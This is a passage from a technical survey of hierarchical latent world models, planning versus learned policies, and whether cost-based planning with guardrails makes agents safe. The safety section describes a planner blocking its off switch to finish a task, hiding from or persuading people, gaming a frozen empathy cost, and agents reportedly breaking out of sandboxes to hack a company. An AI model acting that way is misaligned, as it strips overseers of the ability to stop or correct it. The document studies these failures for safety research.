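In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher levels did lose information about the legs while keeping the robot's position. In a four-room task, they lost information about a second dot that moved on its own and sometimes jumped elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues never told the model which details to drop, but long-range prediction favours information that stays predictable. The effect appeared only where some parts of the state changed at least three times as fast as others. On Push-T, a cube task and real robot recordings, the upper levels kept nearly all the information.

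The table shows the percentage of 50 tasks solved in the four-legged robot's maze. In the last column, the lowest level plans alone but measures its distance to the goal in the best of the upper latent spaces.

| Levels in the model | All levels plan | Only the lowest level plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 18.0 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The more abstract distance accounts for 13 of the 21 points that two levels gain over the flat model, but only 4 of the 55 that three levels gain, so most of the three-level improvement depends on the subgoals. The subgoals give the lower planner a cost it can follow. Along expert recordings in four environments, the distance to the next subgoal fell almost steadily. Its absolute rank correlation with elapsed time was 0.89 to 1.00, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for the distance to the final goal.

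The subgoals also have to come from a suitable latent space. A three-level planner whose levels all shared one latent space, as HWM's do, succeeded about half as often in this maze. In the four rooms and on Push-T, the two designs did about equally well.

Models with more levels need longer recordings for training. Each training example for the four-level model spans 121 motor commands, and Push-T recordings average 125, so this model had only 14% as many examples per pass through the data as the flat model. The four-level model almost never succeeded, and the three-level model also did badly.

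The kind of recorded data matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained two levels separately, the best combination reached 67%, using erratic exploration to train the lower level and purposeful walks to train the upper one. Swapping the two datasets reduced this to 2%. The lower level apparently needs data with many different movements, while the upper level needs movements that lead somewhere.

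### Subgoals the lower level can't reach

Upper-level search can suffer from a new form of model exploitation. If the upper predictor wrongly allows a macro-action that takes the robot straight through the wall, the upper plan looks short and scores well. Its first subgoal lies on the far side, so the lower level drives the robot up to the wall and keeps it there.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Mind the Gap* when they added an HWM-style upper level to a frozen LeWorldModel. The Push-T success rates are percentages, and each is the best that the planner reached over a range of settings.

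| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Two levels, free upper search | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Two levels, search near recorded macro-actions | – | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| The same, with one upper plan for the whole episode | – | 64.0 | 22.0 |

With free search, the second level made planning worse at every distance. The lower level wasn't the main cause, because it succeeded in 73.3% of the 50-step trials when Caselli and colleagues took its subgoals from the recordings.

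They then compared the upper model's predictions for recorded macro-actions with its predictions for the macro-actions CEM chose. For a two-step plan, the recorded macro-actions gave errors of 0.081 at the midpoint and 0.216 at the end, while CEM's gave 0.347 and 0.011. CEM had found macro-actions that the model predicted would end almost exactly at the goal but pass through a midpoint far from the real route. The upper cost counts only the end, so it didn't penalise the bad midpoint, even though the lower level has to reach that midpoint as its subgoal.

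The remedy was to start the upper search from macro-actions computed from real recordings and allow only small changes to them. This helped at 50 and 75 steps. Keeping one upper plan for the whole episode helped further at 50 steps, probably because repeated replanning kept disrupting a good sequence of subgoals. It hurt at 75 steps because the agent could no longer correct a poor plan.

HWM limited its upper search from the start by clipping each entry of a macro-action to the middle 96% of that entry's values in training. That may partly explain its better Push-T results, although it also used the larger DINO-WM. But clipping doesn't guarantee that a subgoal is reachable. When each macro-action had more than four numbers, HWM's upper planner on the robot arm still proposed valid routes, but some subgoals required detours that the lower planner couldn't find.

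Even with such limits, results depend on the random starting points of the search. Liu and colleagues found that three runs of H-JEPA on the same 50 maze tasks solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them, and that together the runs solved 92%.

According to *Panel Discussion*, an attendee's notes from a 2026 workshop, the researcher Alessandro Lazaric argued to LeCun that a plan such as "go to the airport" makes sense only if the planner can rely on the lower levels to handle whatever comes up, and that learning good representations doesn't ensure this. LeCun hoped that suitable levels would emerge from training. In classical MPC, an engineer would have to prove that the lower controller can reach every target the upper one may set. Neither HWM nor H-JEPA has such a proof, and in both the upper planner chooses subgoals without checking whether the lower planner can reach them. *Hierarchical Planning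 with Latent World Models* suggests adding feedback on whether subgoals are reachable.

### How long the longest plans are

HWM's longest plans are in the simulated mazes, where the upper level plans up to 47 macro-actions of 10 steps each, or 470 steps in total. The agent is a simple moving point, and it had 485 steps to reach a goal 13 to 16 cells away. In 2022, Hafner and colleagues wrote that AI was limited to tasks of a few hundred decisions, and these planners are still in that range.

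Plans are shorter for robots with more complicated bodies. In the four-legged robot's maze, H-JEPA's best model plans 100 steps ahead, and an expert needs 82 steps on average for those tasks. On the real robot arm, HWM was trained on segments of at most four seconds and plans two macro-actions at a time. The arm completes longer tasks by replanning.

H-JEPA has also planned 7.2 seconds of movement for real robot recordings, but no robot carried out those plans. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the gripper's planned path followed the expert's. The model needed an extra loss that trained it to recover each action from two successive latent states. Without it, the encoder represented the unchanging background but not the arm, and the model scored zero. Once the loss was added, planning with two levels matched the expert's path more closely than planning with one and used less computation.

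These results are still far from planning the trip to Paris. If the lowest level took half-second steps and each higher level doubled the step length, the agent would need about 16 levels to cover a ten-hour trip in two top-level steps. With H-JEPA's training scheme, a single training example for the top level would last 15 hours. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) speeds up H-JEPA by replacing its repeated search with learned proposals, but it keeps the same doubling over four levels, from 5 to 40 motor commands per step.

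Fixed time steps also suit the trip badly, because standing up takes a second and the flight takes seven hours. Zhang and colleagues propose training the upper levels on segments of varying length and linking them to language so a user could state a goal in words. At the workshop, Shirley Ho similarly suggested that a model could learn its levels from text, because descriptions such as "walk forward one metre" and "walk to the other side of the room" already come at different time scales. LeCun replied that a house cat plans hierarchically without language.

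## Should an agent plan at every step or learn a policy?

A planner does most of its computing when it chooses an action. An agent can instead do that work in advance by training a policy, which then returns an action in a single pass. In his 2026 Brown slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of MPC, and to use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. This fits his definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, because a planner only needs a new cost function for a new task, whereas a policy usually needs more training.

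The exception for the critic is large because the standard way to train a critic, temporal difference learning, is a form of reinforcement learning. TD-MPC2 trains its critic this way and then plans with it, so it combines the two approaches.

An agent can correct its world model without rewards. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, the agent executes the first part of its plan, compares the observed result with the prediction, updates the model and plans again. A single gradient step each time it replanned was enough to raise success substantially.

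Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, found that these updates mostly correct an offset in the predictions. Suppose every predicted final state is wrong by the same vector $b$. The planner then minimises

$$\|s_H + b - g\|^2 = \|s_H - (g - b)\|^2,$$

so it steers towards $g - b$ instead of the goal $g$. Correcting this common shift alone recovered 91% of AdaJEPA's gain. Part of the offset is specific to one episode, so carrying the correction into the next doesn't help and can hurt. Errors that depend on the action have to be learned over many episodes. A method that separates the two kinds of correction raised success by up to 22 points over AdaJEPA.

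### The case against planning

Xing and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from LeCun and want to use the world model as a simulator for training a policy. They argue that planning reacts too slowly when the environment changes quickly, because it repeats its simulations at every step. They add that it usually looks at most 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that it has to sample whole action sequences, usually from simple distributions such as a bell curve. This sampling gets harder as the horizon grows. They conclude that MPC has shown promise mainly in simplified settings such as Go, and struggles with real tasks such as customer service.

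That conclusion is too broad, since thousands of refineries and chemical plants were running MPC by the end of the 1990s. It is much more accurate for planners with models learned from images, because researchers have tested those planners mostly in simulators and on tabletop robot arms.

Whether planning at every step is too slow depends on the planner. V-JEPA 2-AC needs 16 seconds per action, which is far too slow for a moving scene. PLDM, a small joint-embedding planner, took 13.4 seconds for an episode of 200 steps, or about 67 milliseconds per step. A policy was about 100 times faster, taking 0.12 seconds for the whole episode, but PLDM's 15 decisions a second may be enough for a slow-moving robot.

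Some policies are slower than that. RT-2, a robot policy built on a large vision-language model, produces its actions one token at a time. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) cites 1 to 3 decisions a second for its 55-billion-parameter version and about 5 for a smaller one. Policies that generate a whole stretch of movement at once can run at 30 to 100 steps a second. The size and design of the network can therefore affect speed as much as whether the agent searches.

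A known remedy for the short horizon is to add a value function at the end of the rollout. Xing and colleagues include this term in their own formula for an agent that plans with a world model. But, as with any critic, learning the value function usually takes reinforcement learning.

Training a policy inside the model doesn't avoid model exploitation either, because the policy can learn to rely on the same errors.

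The objection about sampling is the strongest. Plain CEM often fails on long tasks because it never samples a good plan. A policy can help by proposing better candidates, and Xing and colleagues accept that an agent may have both a planner and a policy. They also suggest simulating many situations in advance and storing the results for the agent to consult when it acts. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the computation to do before the agent acts.

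### Learning a policy in imagination

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes learning a policy from simulated experience as an alternative to planning from scratch at every decision. The training method does not have to depend on the model's internals, but the simulated dynamics must be accurate.

Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, takes this approach. The version described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps a second.

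Dreamer 4 removed the practice in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three stages:

1. The world model learns to predict the next frame's latent representation from earlier frames and actions.
2. A policy learns to imitate the recorded actions for a given task, and a reward network learns to predict when the task is complete.
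3. The policy practises inside the world model, which stays fixed. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation.

In the third stage, a value network estimates the future reward from each imagined state. If an action leads to at least as much reward as the value network expected, its state goes into a set $D^+$, and otherwise into $D^-$. Training then minimises

$$\frac{0.5}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{0.5}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{0.3}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big),$$

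where $N$ is the total number of states. The first two terms make disappointing actions less likely and the others more likely. Only the sign of the surprise counts, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate. The last term keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from the second stage. This should also limit how far the policy can go in exploiting the model's mistakes, much as staying near a proposal does for a planner.

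Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games, each starting in a new world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, and the improvement was larger for harder items.

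Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. The latent planners covered so far have planned at most a few hundred steps. But Dreamer 4 didn't plan the route to the diamond. People supplied the subgoals here too, through a fixed sequence of task prompts, such as which item to obtain next. Training also gives little weight to distant rewards. It multiplies each reward by 0.997 for every step of delay, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value.

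Searching with Dreamer 4's world model would be slow. The model generates about 21 frames a second on one graphics card, so the 45,000 predictions of a standard CEM search would take about 36 minutes if made one at a time. The edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that covers Dreamer 4 calls slow sampling the model's main drawback. It also compares the model's training to that of large language models, which learn from large amounts of human data before reinforcement learning improves them.

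Dreamer 4 also provides some of the best evidence for LeCun's hope that a world model can learn mostly by watching. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours. The model still gained 85% of the benefit of having every action, according to one measure of image accuracy, and 100% according to another. Dreamer 4 is a generative model, the kind LeCun advises researchers to abandon, so learning by watching evidently doesn't require a joint-embedding model.

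### Planning compared with policies trained without a model

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), Sobal, Zhang, LeCun and colleagues compared PLDM with five methods that learn a policy without a world model. They built 23 reward-free datasets of a point moving through rooms and mazes, and varied the amount and quality of the data.

Four of the methods learn a policy that takes a goal as input. GCBC imitates recorded routes to the goal, while GCIQL, HIQL and CRL also learn which states lead to which goals. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance matches the number of steps between states, then trains a policy to move in any direction in that space.

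The table shows success rates in percent for reaching a goal in the other of two rooms. No recording in the second dataset passes through the door.

| Method | Good data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

PLDM did worst with 3 million steps of good data. Sobal and colleagues think this is because PLDM learns only how actions change the environment, so it gains little from examples of skilled behaviour. PLDM's lead over HIQL on the harder dataset is uncertain because HIQL's results varied by 14 points between training runs.

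Poor data hurt PLDM, the planner, less than it hurt the four goal-conditioned policies. When recordings lasted only 16 steps, none covered the hardest routes, which take about 90. The policies failed because they had trained only on goals close to the starting point, but PLDM could still learn what each step does and combine steps while planning. It also did better than the policies with recordings of random movement. With only a few thousand steps of data, it beat every other method, succeeding almost half the time.

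The planner's clearest advantage was in new mazes. All six methods succeeded in at least 97% of trials when trained and tested in one fixed maze, but after training on as few as five mazes, only PLDM reliably solved new ones. PLDM could also make the point flee from a pursuer without retraining. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost, so the planner maximised the point's latent distance from the pursuer. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, and the goal-conditioned policies couldn't attempt the task because they can only move towards a goal.

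This supports LeCun's argument about new tasks, at least in simple navigation. It doesn't address Xing and colleagues' argument, because none of the five policies was trained inside a world model. Part of PLDM's advantage may come simply from having a model, and a policy that practised in imagined versions of the new mazes might share it. Sobal and colleagues suggest using the planner's output to train a policy where speed matters.

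### Letting a policy propose the plans

A policy can also make the search easier. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train a world model and a policy together with a shared encoder. The training loss is the sum of the usual latent prediction error, the SIGReg penalty against collapse, and an error for the policy.

The policy learns by *flow matching*, which turns random noise into actions. For a recorded stretch of actions $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$, training mixes the two and asks the network $v$ for the direction from the noise to the actions:

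$$A^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \big\| v(A^{(\tau)}, \tau, s, g) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded actions), $s$ is the recent latent states, and $g$ is the goal. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in eight small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different actions. In a test with two doors to the goal, this policy used both doors, while a policy trained to predict the average action mostly used one and sometimes hit a wall.

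The agent can execute the policy's actions directly or use them to plan. To plan, it alternates between sampling five actions from the policy and predicting the state they lead to, until it has a set of complete plans. It then refines and compares the plans much as CriticJEPA does, executes five actions and plans again. Unlike this agent, CriticJEPA trains its proposal networks separately from the world model.

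LeWAM raised average success on contact-rich tasks to 89.7%, from 28.6% for LeWorldModel with CEM. With goals 100 steps away, average success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. LeWAM produced 52.5 plans a second against 1.62, a 32.3-fold speedup. In the simulated cube task, a plan takes about 21 milliseconds and five actions cover a quarter of a second, so planning is no longer too slow for this task.

The next table shows success rates, in percent, on four tasks. In Scene and Puzzle, a robot arm has to operate drawers, windows or buttons.

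| Task | LeWAM's policy alone, 25 steps | LeWAM with planning, 25 steps | LeWorldModel with CEM, 100 steps | LeWAM with planning, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 85.3 | 98.7 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Cube | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 82.0 |
| Scene | 88.0 | 93.3 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Puzzle | 73.3 | 74.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Average | 86.7 | 91.5 | 10.9 | 46.2 |

For goals 25 steps away, planning adds only 4.9 points to the score of the policy alone, and most of that comes from Push-T. The learned policy therefore accounts for most of the headline gain at short range. Planning may contribute more for distant goals, which the policy-only comparison didn't include.

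Fu and colleagues also removed the policy and ran CEM on LeWAM's world model alone. This setup beat LeWorldModel on the cube task (86.0% to 63.8%) but lost on Push-T (84.0% to 92.4%). So joint training doesn't consistently produce a better model for planning, which is further evidence that the policy's proposals matter most.

LeWAM uses its policy to start a Mode-2 search, as LeCun proposed. But it doesn't turn Mode-2 into Mode-1, because the policy imitates recorded actions rather than the planner's. This matters when the recordings are poor, because a policy that imitates random movement will propose random movement. A policy trained to imitate the planner can outperform the recorded actions, but it may also copy plans that exploit errors in the world model.

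*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) goes further and trains the search itself. Its method, RP1, learns a critic from recorded data by temporal difference learning, then trains a network to improve plans. In each round, the world model simulates the current plan, the critic scores the outcome, and the network uses the score and its gradient to change the actions. The agent still plans at every decision, but it searches with a network trained by reinforcement learning instead of CEM's hand-written rules.

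### Robots that act without a planner

Results on real robots don't clearly favor planning or policies. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, aided by subgoal images, beat the imitation policy Octo at placing cups, but an ordinary policy beat a planner on recorded driving scenes.

Fu and colleagues also tested LeWAM on a real arm, but only by executing its policy. They compared it with Diffusion Policy, which learns to generate actions by removing noise, and π0.5, a large vision-language-action model. Each method learned from the same 100 to 200 demonstrations per task. The numbers are successes out of 30.

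| Method | Pick and place a T-shaped block | Push-T | Stack rolls of tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| LeWAM, frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| LeWAM, encoder trained from scratch | 16 | 8 | 6 |

No method did best on all three tasks, and each failed in most of its trials overall. The ranking of π0.5 is especially uncertain because Fu and colleagues trained only its action network. The trials show that a joint-embedding model can support a competitive robot policy, but they don't test whether planning would have improved that policy.

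Another group of robot systems, called world-action models, learns to predict future images and actions together. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) lists several recent attempts to use what these models learn without generating a video at every control step. One of them, Fast-WAM, uses video prediction to shape its policy during training, but skips the prediction and does no search when it acts.

### Agents that work through text

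In his slides, LeCun divides agents into those that map a state to an action and those that plan with a world model. He puts agents based on language models in the first group and says agents in that group cannot predict the effects of their actions.

By late 2026, language-model agents write software and prove theorems over long stretches of work. They write out a plan, predict what a change to a program will do, run the program, read the errors and revise the plan. They could hardly do this without some means of anticipating consequences, so it is wrong to describe them as lacking that ability.

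His description fits the architecture better. A typical language-model agent has no separate world model and doesn't minimise an explicit cost over simulated futures. But it may not need a separate model. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that in a language model the policy and the world model are the same network. A model that has learned to continue text can write a command and also predict the output that would follow. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* cites work in which planning emerged inside networks trained by reinforcement learning, so an agent without a planning module may still plan.

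Xing and colleagues treat the reasoning models o1, o3 and R1 as fast, reactive policies trained without a world model. This understates what the models can do, because they write long chains of intermediate steps before answering and can use more computation on harder problems. LeCun wanted search partly for this ability.

Mistakes are easier to find and undo in text than in the physical world. An agent that writes software can run a test in seconds, get an exact error message and restore the previous version, so it can often try an action where a robot would have to predict the result. A robot that drops a plate can't undo it, and its camera images don't show which movement was wrong. The success of language-model agents therefore counts against LeCun's general claim about reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether a policy is enough for a robot to clear a dinner table.

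Likewise, PLDM's success in new mazes is evidence about navigation and gives no reason to replace a language-model agent with a latent planner in customer service. The joint-embedding planners move a dot, a robot or a car towards a goal that a camera can show. Customer service has no goal image, and much of what matters there, such as what the customer wants, isn't visible.

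## Does planning against an explicit cost make an agent safe?

LeCun also argues that planning makes an agent safe. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, promised systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His reasoning has four steps:

1. The agent acts by searching for actions that minimise a stated cost.
2. This cost includes guardrail terms, which the planner evaluates at every predicted state and at every level of the hierarchy.
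3. The guardrail terms are immutable.
4. The agent therefore pursues the goal people give it, and can't choose an action that it predicts will violate a guardrail.

LeCun put the conclusion more strongly in February 2026. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a system, by construction, "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* reports that he considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

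The agent does not plan every action against the cost. In LeCun's Mode-1, a policy picks the action without using the world model or the cost, so no guardrail applies. A policy that imitates a careful planner will usually be careful too, but the imitation is only approximate. The obvious fix is to simulate the policy's action and check the guardrails before executing it, which gives up some of the speed that made Mode-1 attractive.

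### A penalty is not a constraint

One way to include guardrails is to add them to the task cost:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_H) + \sum_{k=1}^{H} \sum_j w_j\, G_j(s_k),$$

where $G_j$ is zero while the agent respects guardrail $j$ and positive otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight. The other way is to make them constraints:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_j(s_k) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } j, k.$$

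Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a crowded corridor. The shortcut lowers the task cost by 10 and adds a safety penalty of 8, so the total cost falls by 2 and the planner takes it, even though it has correctly predicted the safety violation. Doubling the penalty's weight raises the penalty to 16, which keeps the robot out of the corridor until an urgent parcel comes along and the shortcut lowers the task cost by 20. With a hard constraint, the planner rejects the shortcut no matter how much it would lower the task cost.

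A high weight on a safety penalty works only if the designer can bound what the agent could gain from a violation. A smooth penalty can also make small violations worthwhile. If going a distance $d$ past a safety line gains the agent $d$ and incurs a penalty of $wd^2$, the best choice is $d = 1/(2w)$, which is above zero for any finite $w$. A penalty that rises steeply right from the line avoids this.

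LeCun's slides call the guardrails "objective terms" and "costs" that the planner minimises, but his claim that the system *must* respect them requires the hard constraints of the second formula. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) note in *JEPA-Shield* that a sampling planner has nothing to average if none of its samples satisfies such constraints, and that the average of several permitted plans can be forbidden. The agent also needs something safe to do when no permitted plan exists, for example when the cart is already too close to the wall to brake in time.

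Still, a penalty is better than no penalty. The driving planner that scored plans only by their distance to a goal image lost many points once the benchmark included safety terms in its score.

### What immutability protects

A fixed guardrail doesn't change during training, but it fails if the configurator sets its weight to zero or if further training of the encoder changes what the guardrail's input means. Developers could prevent both failures by freezing the encoder and not letting the configurator change the guardrail's weight.

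Making the intrinsic cost immutable also preserves any mistakes in it. In LeCun's 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost cannot be changed by learning or by external modification. Taken literally, this would stop the developers from correcting a badly written guardrail. He presumably means that the cost can't be modified while the agent is running, and that corrections are left for the next version. In that case, safety depends on people noticing the mistake and being able to stop the agent.

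### Nobody knows how to write "empathy"

Steven Byrnes (2023) gives the most detailed critique of the proposal's safety in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, who researches the motivation of brain-like AI, argues that nobody knows how to code the intrinsic cost so that a highly capable agent would be kind or controllable. LeCun's paper covers this in only a few phrases, such as one about finding people's pain unpleasant, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation.

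In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human in pain right now?" A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the developers then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes points out that this network might give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot. The ratings measure signs of well-being, which the agent can produce without improving anyone's well-being.

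A frozen network is also vulnerable to model exploitation, in which the planner exploits errors in the cost instead of the dynamics. The agent might discover that films of happy people score well, and then that certain odd textures make them score even better. The critic has the same weakness because it learned from past situations, and an agent able to invent new technology would consider plans unlike anything the critic had learned from. If the critic wrongly gives one of those plans a low cost, the search will tend to find it.

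Byrnes argues that a proposal to engineer a new intelligent species would have to settle the question of motivation before the work went ahead. He therefore does not excuse the vagueness about motivation in LeCun's paper on the grounds that the paper is an early sketch and every part of it is vague. He accepts that a solution probably exists in principle, since something in human brains makes most people care about others.

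*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, proposes adding a module called the Altruism Controller. It would record how much social terms, and terms such as power and resources, normally contribute to each plan's appeal. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on gaining resources, that would trigger replanning at a higher level. The response concedes that the module could fail, or that the robot could tamper with it, as it could with the "immutable" cost. It also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans follow sound ethics and science. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code would do that, even if only one person's opinions counted.

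Byrnes's argument is strong against guardrails such as empathy and submission, which no one can yet measure. It is much weaker against "don't run people over", because engineers can define a collision and label examples of it. A warehouse robot may need only guardrails that can be defined this way, but an agent that does scientific research or manages a company would also need guardrails like empathy and submission.

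### Why a planner might avoid being switched off

Byrnes also argues that several of the drives in LeCun's paper would push an agent away from human control. A robot driven to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if people might not recharge it. Curiosity gives it a reason to resist people who might keep it from exploring anything new.

LeCun's 2026 diagrams have a task cost and guardrails in place of these drives, which answers part of the objection. But ordinary tasks can have the same effect. Byrnes cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Suppose a robot predicts a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers the coffee, and failing to deliver has a cost of 10. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected cost of 1. If blocking the switch adds an effort cost of 0.2 and ensures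 delivery, the planner blocks it, even if the robot has no drive to survive or dominate.

A guardrail that adds more than 0.8 to the cost of blocking the switch would change the agent's decision. This is LeCun's best reply, and his "submission to humans" is meant to cover such cases. But a rule about blocking the switch doesn't cover hiding from the person or talking them out of using it, so the designer needs either a rule for each method or a general definition of submission.

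The planners in today's experiments are not capable enough to test this argument. A model that predicts how a block on a table will move over the next few seconds doesn't represent the agent's off switch. The problem would begin with an agent whose model includes people's decisions and whose horizon or critic extends far enough ahead for those decisions to affect which plan it chooses.

In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun discussed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The incident doesn't refute his own design, because those agents weren't built to it. But if he is right about the cause, pursuing the assigned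 objective is not enough to make an agent safe, and the protection has to come from the guardrails or from outside the agent.

### Guardrails on predicted states

Even a perfectly written guardrail can only check the states the model predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model trained on data in which a simulated robot never entered a forbidden region. When the model simulated the robot driving in, the next predicted image showed it back in a safe place. A guardrail applied to the later states of that rollout would detect no violation.

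The latent state may also omit information about a danger. In one H-JEPA experiment, the upper levels lost information about a second dot that moved on its own. If that dot were a pedestrian, a guardrail at those levels could not protect the pedestrian, although LeCun's slides say that guardrails ensure safety at every level. The lower level could still apply the guardrail, but only within its shorter horizon.

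### What robust MPC can prove

Classical control has a way to allow for prediction errors. Let $g(s)$ be the distance from danger, and suppose the true state after $k$ steps is always within $r_k$ of the predicted state $\hat s_k$. The planner then requires

$$g(\hat s_k) \ge r_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

and the true distance can't fall below zero. The region of possible true states around the predicted path is called a *tube*.

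This is useful only if the tube stays narrow. Where the dynamics amplify errors, the tube soon becomes so wide that it rules out almost every plan. Robust MPC therefore plans corrections along with the actions. If these corrections shrink deviations at every step, the tube stays within a fixed width.

Proving that a model predictive controller is safe requires a state that captures the danger, a known bound on the model's errors and a definition of the unsafe states. Proving safety beyond the planning horizon also requires a backup controller that works from any state where the plan might end. Engineers can often supply these for a refinery or a vehicle, but a latent model trained on video comes with none of them.

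### Safety filters in latent space

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to a state from which the agent can't avoid failure. Let $\ell(s)$ be negative in failed states. The safety value is the worst margin the agent will reach if it does its best to escape:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ \ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(\mathrm{Pred}(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The cart that is 0.15 m from its safety margin and needs 0.25 m to stop has $\ell = 0.15$ but $V = -0.10$, so it has not failed yet but will. A filter acting on $V$ would have made it brake earlier, even if the task planner's horizon was too short to reach the wall.

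*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) learned $V$ inside a world model, with a trained classifier as $\ell$. This lets filters handle failures that are hard to write as formulas, such as spilling a liquid. But the latent state had 544 dimensions, far too many to solve for $V$ exactly, so the learned $V$ is an approximation and lacks the classical guarantee. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set the constraint with an image while the robot is in use. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tried a latent filter on a real humanoid robot that had to walk around a bin.

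If a safe state and an unsafe one share a latent state, the filter can reject the unsafe one only by rejecting both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs, and the one with a separate encoder for safety rejected the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. The latent space that suits the planner may therefore be a poor one for the safety filter.

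### Measuring the error bound

Two groups that built on LeWorldModel in 2026 used *conformal prediction* to set the missing error limit from data. Suppose a group measures the largest prediction error in each of 99 recorded trajectories that the model has not trained on, and the 90th smallest of these errors is 30 cm. If the next trajectory comes from the same source, its error will stay within 30 cm with a probability of at least 90%.

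*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to errors in the latent state. Its planner propagates the measured error limit along the rollout, plans corrections to keep the tube narrow, and requires the whole tube to stay in a region that a calibrated classifier marks as safe. The tube must also stay among latent states like those in the calibration data, which limits the planner's chance to exploit unfamiliar ones. In tests that included a height limit for a cube and an angle limit for a robot's joint, the method was safer and succeeded more often than other latent planners.

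A strict guarantee needs a lot of data. Nath and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability equally among the steps, so 5% over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step. At that level, the formula gives an infinite error limit if there are fewer than 399 calibration examples.

Kim and colleagues translate the predictions back into physical quantities. They freeze LeWorldModel and train one network to turn predicted latent states into the vehicle's motion and another to mark obstacles in the current image. A shield keeps the opening part of a plan only if the vehicle could then stop with every position in the tube satisfying the constraints. The shield checks candidate plans during the search and checks the final plan again afterwards.

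In simulated parking with a tractor and trailer, the vehicle violated a constraint in 34.4% of trials without the shield and in none with it. Success also rose with the shield, from 60.4% to 82.3%. The full method had no violations in 288 trials across three parking tasks, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%.

| What a safety proof needs | Classical robust MPC | Nath and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
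|---|---|---|---|
| State | Physical quantities | Latent state from recent images | Physical motion decoded from latent states |
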